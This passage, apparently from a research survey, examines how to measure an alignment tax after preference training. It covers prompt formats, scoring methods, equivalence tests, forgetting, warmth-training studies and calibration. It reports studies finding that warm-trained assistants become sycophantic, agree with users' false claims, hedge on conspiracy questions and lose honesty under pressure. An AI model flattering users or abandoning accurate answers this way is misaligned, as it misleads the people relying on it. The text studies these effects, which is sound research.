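Repeated sampling works only on questions that are hard to guess. A model that gives the right answer 5% of the time will give it at least once in 20 attempts with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. But on a question with four options, 20 random guesses will include the right answer 99.7% of the time.

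### Prompts and chat templates

The text around a question can affect a model's score more than training does. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, the same problems in four formats. The table shows the percentage it solved on the MATH500 test and on average across five tests.

| Format | MATH500 | Average of five tests |
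|---|---|---|
| Description of a user and an assistant who reasons inside marked tags | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's chat template | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 69.0 | 38.2 |

The model's parameters were the same in every row, so the differences in score don't reflect differences in ability. If researchers had tested this base model only in the first format, they would have credited all of a finished assistant's score to its later training. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer text in the original training data, which would explain why the base model already answered like an assistant when given only a question.

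Testing a base model with a bad prompt can make later training look more effective than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below its score in other evaluations, and several of the trained models scored lower than their starting models had in those evaluations. However, those evaluations used different test set-ups, which might have raised the trained models' scores too.

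Worked examples often help a base model a lot. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the Gemma-2-9B base model's accuracy by 20 to 54 points, depending on the problem set, and closed much of the gap with its assistant version. The base model still used the required numbered steps for its reasoning at most 22% of the time, so scoring only answers in that format would have missed most of the improvement.

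Assistants can depend on examples too. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their assistant versions and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. On the GSM8K word problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant solved about 58% without examples, 33 points below its base model. With eight examples it solved 91.5% and the gap shrank to four points, so most of the original gap was not due to lost ability.

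The size of that gap is uncertain, because Munjal and colleagues sampled the two kinds of model differently. They made each base model start its attempts with different words, while the assistants' attempts varied only by chance. The base models may therefore have tried a wider range of solutions. The assistants had also gone through their developers' full training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

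Testers must also decide whether to use a chat template, the fixed text and markers that separate the user's words from the model's. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template while keeping the rest of the prompt the same lowered mathematics accuracy in all six models tested, usually by a lot. So using the template an assistant trained with, which might seem fairest, can lower its score.

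The template may be a poor fit. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticizes the chat version of the exam MMLU-Pro in a widely used testing program because the program's prompt prevents Qwen 3 models from reasoning in a marked section before they answer, as they are meant to.

Many researchers leave out the chat template. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) does so for all but one of its standard tests of DPO-trained models, which makes the scores easier to compare with earlier ones but tests the models in a format unlike a conversation. Leaving out the template doesn't always change which model scores higher. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ranking of answers. The assistant models beat their base models at every size with and without the template, though the margin changed.

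### Scoring exact text and scoring meaning

Exact match can miss a large share of correct answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared it with model judges on questions about supplied passages. Exact-match scores were at least 15.9 points lower, and human ratings confirmed that those scores were too low, not that the judges' scores were too high. Exact match can also miss correct code-like answers. In *Less Is More* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote database-style queries that matched the reference text 26.7% of the time but returned the right results 43.3% of the time.

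Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, showed how much the scoring method can distort a comparison. They tested assistants with 12 wordings of the same instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When a language model graded its written answers instead, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across the wordings.

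Some of the sensitivity to wording was real, because rewording the prompt can change whether a model solves a difficult problem as well as how it writes the answer. Human graders checked the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 wordings. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were either right every time or wrong every time, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test.

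Mathematics has the same problem because one quantity can be written in many ways. Munjal and colleagues found that the assistant version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model on MATH500 under a standard grader, but only 0.8 points below under a second program, Math-Verify. Math-Verify was not simply more lenient, because it raised the assistant's score from 78.0% to 84.4% but lowered the base model's from 88.8% to 85.2%.

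Model judges also make errors. *CLEV* (2025) found that they correctly treated "Salma Hayek" and "Salma Hayek Pinault" as the same person, but sometimes overlooked important differences or ignored the reference answer. A careful comparison therefore needs people to check a sample of the judgments, as Hua and colleagues did.

A formatting failure doesn't always hide a right answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) marks an answer wrong if its program can't extract it, because following the required format is part of the test. After its authors improved the extraction for Korean questions, they read 160 of the remaining failures and found no valid final answer in any of them. Whether format should count depends on what the score is for. Format matters to a company whose software reads the model's output, but it is weak evidence of what the model knows.

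### Three tasks before and after DPO

Yuan scored answers by meaning and also tested whether the model had kept its ability. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about 4 billion parameters. Yuan trained it first with SFT on 862 examples about companies' financial filings, then with DPO on 549 preference pairs, repeating the DPO stage eight times with different random seeds. In 378 of the pairs, the preferred answer was detailed prose and the rejected one was a shortened version without the numbers and dates. In the other 171, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool.

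The longer prose answers would have affected ordinary DPO through their length alone, so Yuan used the average log-probability per token, $\ell_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss on each pair was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) - 0.5\,\ell_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

$$m = 0.5\,\big[\ell_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\ell_\theta(y_l\mid x)+\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

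Here $m$ is the preference margin, and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same average under the SFT model. The last term of the loss, the retention term, rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable.

Yuan tested the model on three tasks with 160 questions each. In the extraction task, it had to copy a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date from a passage. In the JSON task, it had to write a structured command for the right tool. In the routing task, it had to reply with one of five category labels.

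About halfway through training, when the preference margin reached 3, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under strict matching but 98.8% when scored by meaning. The model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", so with strict matching alone the study would have wrongly reported a collapse. Yuan had noticed the change in a trial run and set the rule for accepting both forms before the main runs.

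### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can easily miss a large loss of ability, yet researchers often conclude that training preserved an ability because the scores before and after don't differ significantly. For example, a drop in accuracy from 80% to 74% on 100 questions isn't significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the true change runs from −15.8 to +3.8 points, which includes a severe loss.

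Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the change is large enough to matter and looks for evidence against it. The researcher first chooses $\delta$, the largest change small enough to ignore, and then tries to reject both the possibility that the true change is $-\delta$ or worse and the possibility that it is $+\delta$ or more. If each test uses a 5% error rate, the researcher can reject both exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. With $\delta = 5$ points, the 100-question test does not show equivalence. A fall from 80% to 78% on 10,000 questions does, because the interval is −2.9 to −1.1 points, even though the fall is statistically significant.

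GPT-4's average exam score would pass with a five-point limit, but the individual exams are too short to pass. Yuan also chose a five-point limit and required two intervals to pass, one reflecting variation between the eight runs and the other variation between questions. At least seven of the eight runs also had to stay within five points individually.

| Task | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | Change (points) | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Runs within 5 points |
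|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

Extraction passed, but JSON did not, because its loss could have been slightly more than five points. Both JSON intervals are below zero, so some loss was almost certainly real. Few of the JSON errors were about format. Across the eight runs, 45 answers changed from right to wrong, of which 35 named the wrong company and 3 were unreadable.

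Formatting errors also explain only part of the drop in routing accuracy. By the end, 10.6% of replies did not begin with a valid label, often because the model had invented one, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Another 25.8% gave a valid label that was wrong. Even if all the replies without a valid label were counted as correct, accuracy would have been only about 74%, almost 20 points below its starting level.

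In routing, invalid labels peaked at 19.6% of replies around the middle of training and then became less common, while wrong labels kept increasing. The final score was therefore slightly better than the halfway score, even though the model was choosing the wrong category more often.

This is good evidence of worse performance, but it doesn't prove that the ability was lost. Yuan did not try to recover it with worked examples or brief retraining. The SFT data also included 130 routing examples, so DPO may have undone some of what the model learned in SFT without harming any ability the base model had.

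Changes in the right answer's probability didn't predict the loss in score well either. Per token, that probability fell by a factor of about 2.8 in the JSON task and 4.3 in routing, but routing lost more than eight times as many points. In extraction, the right answers became somewhat less probable, but the log probability of wrong alternatives fell two to three and a half times as much, so a right answer could still be the model's first choice.

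Yuan's results come from one small model in which training changed only 0.034% of the parameters. Another language model wrote the preference data, and the rejected answers were easy to tell from the preferred ones. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its one-label answers were least like the preferred prose, but three tasks are too few to establish that. Extraction may also have held up because at least 81 of its 160 questions concerned the same company and section as a filing used for the preference data. Without a control run that omitted the retention term, it is unclear whether the term limited the damage or contributed to it.

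### Brief retraining and internal states

Retraining can reveal knowledge that a test misses. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on facts about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

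Next they retrained copies of the model with one pass through half of the old questions and tested the copies on the other half. Accuracy was about 96% even for a copy made at the end of the new training. The retraining had not included the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of drop in accuracy spurious forgetting. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) estimates that 50 to 100 examples are often enough to reverse it, while reversing true forgetting requires extensive retraining.

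*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces forgetting to two kinds of change inside the model. Recall of one set of old facts collapsed during training on new facts, partly recovered without further practice, and then slowly declined. Early training had moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. This disrupted recall but left the differences between the representations mostly intact, and subtracting the shared movement eliminated the collapse. Changes specific to each fact built up more slowly and caused the lasting loss.

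Yuan's routing errors followed a loosely similar pattern, in which invalid labels rose temporarily and wrong labels rose steadily. But Palit and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both trained models on new facts, and neither team studied preference training. Their experiments show that accuracy can fall dramatically while knowledge stays almost intact, but they don't show how often this explains an alignment tax.

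### Comparing answers question by question

An average score can stay level while a model loses some facts and gains others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the individual answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right in nearly 30 combinations of model and training. The worked examples they gave base models were meant only to teach the answer format. General training as an assistant caused substantial gains in mathematics and low to moderate losses, the largest of them in culture and factual knowledge.

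They subtracted the changes they expected from lucky guesses. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{post}}$, their estimate of right answers lost by luck is

$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\mathrm{post}}).$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, this comes to 2% of the questions. The correction may be too small. If a model guessed correctly on 6.7% of the questions before training and still has to guess on them afterward, it will miss three-quarters of them, or 5% of all questions. Harmon and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would have answered some questions differently from one run to the next.

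Answer format also affected their results. Some models trained on code answered with a number when the test required the letter beside it, or put the answer inside a program. Harmon and colleagues warn that a lower score may reflect a failure to bring out knowledge the model still has.

Multiple-choice formats can't explain every loss, though. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) measured knowledge of economics without multiple-choice questions, and six base models still generally outperformed their chat versions. Its tests come from raw text, which may favor models trained only to predict text.

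A decisive experiment would compare copies of one model from just before and just after preference training. Researchers would give both copies the same questions in several formats, with and without worked examples, and use separate questions to choose the best format for each copy. They would score the answers by meaning, have people check a sample, and decide in advance how small a difference in accuracy would count as negligible. If a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong, equally often in each direction, about 2,700 questions would give a 90% chance of showing that the true change in accuracy was under two percentage points.

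If a loss remained, researchers would briefly retrain both copies on other questions, along with a third model that had never had the ability. If the preference-trained copy quickly caught up with the earlier copy on questions left out of the retraining, while the third model stayed far behind, the ability would have survived and preference training would have changed only how the model answered. If the preference-trained copy improved no faster than the third model, the ability would probably have been lost.

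## Does a warm tone itself cause errors?

Companies often train assistants to sound friendly, which ideally would change only the wording of their answers. One 2026 study concluded that a warm tone makes models less accurate, but another from the same year concluded that much of the loss of accuracy comes from the extra training itself, whatever its tone.

### Five assistants trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound like a close friend, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models that were already trained as assistants on the warm replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o.

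The original and warm models answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers by meaning. Warmth training raised the share of wrong answers by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was largest on MedQA (8.6 points) and smallest on TriviaQA (4.9). The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test, so the average relative increase was about 60%.

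Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, give the example of a user asking whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model said they were and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there".

Personal remarks in the prompt could make the gap larger. When the user expressed sadness, for instance by mentioning bad news, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals. The gap shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness had no significant effect. Across all prompts in which users stated a wrong answer, with or without such remarks, the gap averaged 11 points.

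The warm models seemed to keep their general ability. Their scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

### The range of 10 to 30 points

The article's abstract gives an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, a range entirely above the average of 7.43. Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at this range. It most likely comes from a breakdown by model and situation in an earlier version of the article, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The table shows, for part of that breakdown, how many points warmth training added to the error rate.

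| Model | Question alone | User is sad | User states a wrong answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The full breakdown also covers anger, happiness, closeness, status and stakes. The increases range from 0.25 to 27.5 points, and only about a third reach 10. When the prompt contained only the question, only Mistral-Small had an increase above 10 points. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases, while the average increase for ordinary questions is 7.43 points.

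The press release gives the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a different claim. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions, an increase of 10 percentage points would bring its error rate to 30%, but 10% more errors would bring it only to 22%.

The breakdown also shows that sadness affected the models unevenly. The original models were about as accurate with sad users as with others, so the extra errors came from the warm models. But the gap widened in only three of the five models, and it shrank in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

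### Training on cold replies

Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o to check whether any further training would have caused the same errors. They used the same conversations, but had GPT-4o remove reassurance, exclamation marks and words such as "we" from the warm replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models', and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

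This is good evidence that SFT on these conversations doesn't always lower accuracy. But a cold tone isn't neutral. In Ibrahim and colleagues' earlier version, cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Learning to be direct may have helped, and that gain could hide some damage from the training. The cold version of GPT-4o also trained at a lower learning rate than the warm one, because the cold training was less stable.

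### Training with no change of tone

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added the missing control, a model trained on the original replies, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the collection of ChatGPT conversations, enlarging it to 15,870, and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

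One copy of each model learned from the original replies, another from warm replies, and a third from replies whose tone fitted the topic: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for personal troubles. The table shows scores in percent for the starting model, then for the copies that learned from the original, warm and fitted replies.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
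|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39 / 25 / 41 / 30 | 83 / 84 / 80 / 91 | 82 / 55 / 59 / 65 |
| TriviaQA | 66 / 64 / 60 / 59 | 54 / 49 / 45 / 49 | 49 / 35 / 44 / 37 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 65 / 65 / 68 | 82 / 73 / 76 / 75 | 73 / 70 / 71 / 71 |
| MedQA | 59 / 57 / 56 / 61 | 66 / 63 / 62 / 61 | 68 / 58 / 59 / 58 |

Training with no change of tone often lowered accuracy as much as warmth training did. DeepSeek-R1's score on GSM8K fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original replies and to 59% after training on warm ones. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, which both studies used, the three warm copies lost an average of 5.9 points, close to the loss in the Oxford study, while the copies with no change of tone lost 6.3. Without these controls, the warm copies' loss would have looked like an effect of warmth.

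Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to a mismatch between the training conversations, many of which run for several exchanges, and the tests, which mostly involve one question and one answer. This explanation is a form of the forgetting view.

### Why the two controls disagree

Shi and colleagues trained their models harder than the Oxford team did. The Oxford models went through about 200 updates, if each conversation counts as one example, while Shi and colleagues' models went through about 500, at twice the learning rate. The Oxford training hardly affected mathematics, as every warm model stayed within 3 points of its original score on GSM8K. Shi and colleagues' heavier training clearly could do general damage. Their control with no change of tone therefore shows how much harm their training did, but the Oxford training may have done less.

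The two studies also never ran their controls on the same model. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of only their three largest models, while all of Shi and colleagues' models were small. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies, and it has no cold version. DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy fell most, is unusual because it normally reasons at length before it answers. ChatGPT's replies contain no such reasoning, so training the model to imitate them in any tone may have taught it to skip that step.

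The replies also differed in more than tone. The originals came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, and rewriting them may have corrected mistakes or made the wording more like that of current models. The copies with no change of tone could therefore have done worse for reasons unrelated to warmth. A cleaner control than either team used would be to have the same model rewrite every reply in a neutral tone.

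Finally, the two studies tested accuracy differently. In the Oxford study, accuracy fell in free answers of up to 300 tokens but mostly not on the multiple-choice MMLU. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA and scored TriviaQA by exact match, so they may have missed some of the errors that warmth causes in conversation. Their version of GSM8K asked for just a number, and the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B solved 39% of the problems that way, compared with 77% in the Oxford study, where it could reason step by step.

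Shi and colleagues also had little chance of finding an increase in sycophancy. Their test covered philosophical, scientific and political opinions, and the starting models already agreed with the user more than 93% of the time. They did not test prompts in which the user states a wrong answer to a factual question, where the Oxford study found some of its largest gaps.

### Asking for warmth in the prompt

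An instruction in the prompt changes a model's tone without changing its parameters, so forgetting can't explain any errors that follow. Shi and colleagues also tested this, and their results are some of the best evidence against the claim in their title. They gave Llama 3.1 8B four increasingly warm instructions, then the Oxford study's instruction to adopt the manner of a closest friend. The table shows accuracy in percent. Medical-o1 is a set of medical reasoning problems.

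| Instruction | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Medical-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, no emotional language | 74.3 | 55.0 | 43.4 |
| Light warmth | 74.4 | 56.0 | 43.9 |
| Moderate warmth | 73.7 | 53.0 | 39.6 |
| Extreme warmth | 67.7 | 51.6 | 33.7 |
| Oxford warmth prompt | 57.9 | 42.6 | 21.7 |

A little warmth didn't lower accuracy, but the warmest instructions lowered it a lot. Some of the loss on the two multiple-choice tests could come from chatty answers that didn't follow the required format. Formatting is less likely to explain the loss on Medical-o1, where GPT-4o graded the answers by meaning and accuracy still fell by half. When told to be warm only on emotional topics and direct elsewhere, Llama did better on all three tests than with no warmth.

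The effect depends heavily on the model. With the Oxford prompt, GPT-4o-mini lost about 1 point on TruthfulQA and 2 on MedQA, and gained 2 on Medical-o1. It lost 11 points on TriviaQA, but exact-match scoring may have penalized correct answers that were worded in a friendlier way. On GSM8K, the same prompt raised Llama's score from 39% to 65%, probably because it led the model to write out more of its reasoning.

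Ibrahim and colleagues also found mixed results from prompting. On questions without personal remarks, their prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 points and raised Llama-70B's by 4.4. When users stated a wrong answer, Qwen-32B lost 9.3 points and Llama-70B gained half a point.

### Warm answers on matched tasks

If a mismatch between training and tests causes the losses, training on examples that resemble the tests should avoid them. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 such examples, including practice problems from GSM8K and MedQA, and had GPT-4o write one set of warm answers and one with a fitted tone. After training on the warm answers, the three models lost an average of only 0.6 points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. DeepSeek-R1's score on GSM8K stayed at 82%.

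This agrees with their explanation but doesn't establish it. The new set was less than a third the size of the old one, so the models also received much less training. The new experiment also lacked a version without a change of tone, and including one had been the main strength of the first experiment.

Training on the warm answers also did little to make the models warmer, so the results are weak evidence about whether warmth causes errors. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates the empathy of answers to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, Llama's score rose from 3.47 to 3.61, compared with 4.28 after warm training on the ChatGPT conversations. Qwen3's score fell.

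One result from this experiment still counts against warmth. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. For example, one prompt demands a persuasive article claiming that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax. The honesty scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Before training | Warm answers | Fitted tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
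| Qwen3 8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68 | 55 | 62 |

The warm copies scored lowest in all three cases. Llama's score fell 23 points, nearly four standard errors on a test of 125 questions. The warm and fitted copies learned from the same prompts, so a mismatch of topics can't explain the difference between them. But the fitted answers included firm corrections of users' mistakes, so part of the difference may come from practice at disagreeing rather than less warmth.

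The changes in MASK scores are also hard to reconcile with a simple effect of warmth. After training on the ChatGPT conversations, all three warm copies scored higher than the copies with no change of tone, and Qwen3's warm copy scored 65%, more than twice its starting score. A model doesn't contradict anything when it refuses to write the article, so the score may partly reflect how readily a model refuses.

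### Users' emotions

Shi and colleagues also tested whether emotional users receive less accurate answers. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 test questions. They then tested Llama and DeepSeek-R1 on these questions before and after training on the matched tasks.

The largest loss was in an original model, Llama, whose accuracy on Medical-o1 fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred users to crisis services instead of answering the question. Accuracy was 42% when the emotional sentence came before the question and 17% when it came after. The warm copy lost only 4 points on the same problems, from 53% to 49%.

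On TriviaQA, emotional sentences lowered the original Llama's score by 4 points and its warm copy's by 5, while they lowered the original DeepSeek-R1's score by 4 points and its warm copy's by 1. Warmth therefore did not consistently make the models more sensitive to emotion, whereas in the Oxford study sadness mainly affected the warm models. The results may differ because the matched training made these copies only slightly warmer. Emotional sentences also raised honesty on MASK in every version of both models, so an upset user doesn't always get a less honest answer.

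Models can also become more sympathetic without agreeing with users more. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* tested nine leading models with and without personalization to the user. Personalization generally increased emotional validation. It also led models acting as advisers to challenge users' assumptions more, but models acting as social peers to give up their positions more often.

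### From tone to preference training

The main experiments in both studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they are evidence about tone more than about preference training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that human raters may reward warmth over correctness. That would connect their result to the sycophancy models learn from raters.

Shi and colleagues came closer in a small additional experiment with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge model scored how well they recognized and responded to the user's feelings. The reward also included the judge's ratings of qualities such as accuracy, but nothing checked the answers against a reference.

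The model's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA did not change, and its MedQA score rose by 2 points. Its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%, a drop of about two standard errors, and its MASK score fell from 26% to 20%, a drop of about one standard error. Exact-match scoring may again have exaggerated the drop on TriviaQA.

These results are weak evidence that rewarding empathy can reduce factual accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained one model once and did not train a second copy with a reward for something other than empathy, so the losses could come from the reinforcement learning itself. They raised the same objection to the Oxford study.

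## What happens to confidence and to saying "I don't know"

Training can leave a model's accuracy unchanged and still make the model harder to rely on, because its confidence no longer shows which answers are likely to be wrong. For example, GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed after RLHF, but its confidence became less informative. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model guesses or answers "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

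### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers can measure confidence by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, asking the model to state a number, or sampling many answers and seeing how often they agree.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into $B$ bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

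$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\rvert.$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of those answers that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. In the invented example below, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after training.

| Confidence | Answers before | Right before | Answers after | Right after |
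|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 15 (50%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| 90% | 30 | 27 (90%) | 80 | 58 (72.5%) |

The calibration error is 0 before training and $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.175 = 0.16$ afterward. Someone who acted only on answers with 90% confidence would have made 3 mistakes in 30 answers before training and 22 in 80 after it.

A model that gave every answer 70% confidence would also have a calibration error of 0 here, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. In the example, AUROC falls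 from 0.70 to 0.55.

If calibration is the only problem, a user can correct for it by reading "90%" as "72.5%". This relabeling can't help when wrong answers are given as much confidence as right ones.

### GPT-4 and the effect of rewards

In 2023, OpenAI reported GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU. It grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them and checked how often the options in each group were correct. The base model was highly calibrated, but calibration was significantly worse after the later training. The comparison covers all the training that followed text prediction, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

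There is a good theoretical reason to expect the result. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that training on text prediction corrects miscalibration because miscalibration raises the loss. Suppose that on many questions with two possible answers, a model gives one answer a 70% probability, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a base model to have learned such easy improvements, provided it can tell before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer.

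Rewards work differently. Suppose two answers have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, and the reward for each equals that chance. If the model gives the first answer with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q,$$

which keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1. The KL penalty stops the model short of that. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability from 60% to 92%. The answer is still right only 60% of the time. Accuracy on sampled answers meanwhile improves from 52% to 58%, because the model gives its best guess more often.

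In this idealized case, confidence levels stay in the same order. The same calculation turns 55% into 77% and 80% into 99.9%, so adjusting the reported levels could restore calibration. Real preference training may do more damage, because a reward that favors pleasing but wrong answers can make them more probable than right ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Many of the assistants were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

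The most relevant of these experiments compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same kind of loss as text prediction and DPO doesn't. However, the experiment covered only one family of models, and under the theory DPO doesn't guarantee calibration but doesn't necessarily harm it either.

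Preference training is not the only cause of miscalibration. Base models became underconfident in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others.

### Does stated confidence survive?

One reply is that preference training distorts a model's probabilities but leaves it able to say how sure it is. The evidence for this is mixed. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples. In some later studies, stated confidence did worse than computed confidence on less common questions, or worse than agreement among sampled answers. The 2026 paper adds that which measure does better can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers.

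Stated confidence has mostly done poorly in recent measurements. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for computed confidence. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had recalibrated only the computed values. But when they also recalibrated stated confidence, it helped predict when a model would decline to answer, beyond what the computed values predicted.

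The conversation format may be part of the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that assistants are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this as a basic cause of miscalibration and proposes a way to reduce it without retraining. If a model's stated confidence changes with who appears to have written the answer, that confidence can't depend only on what the model knows.

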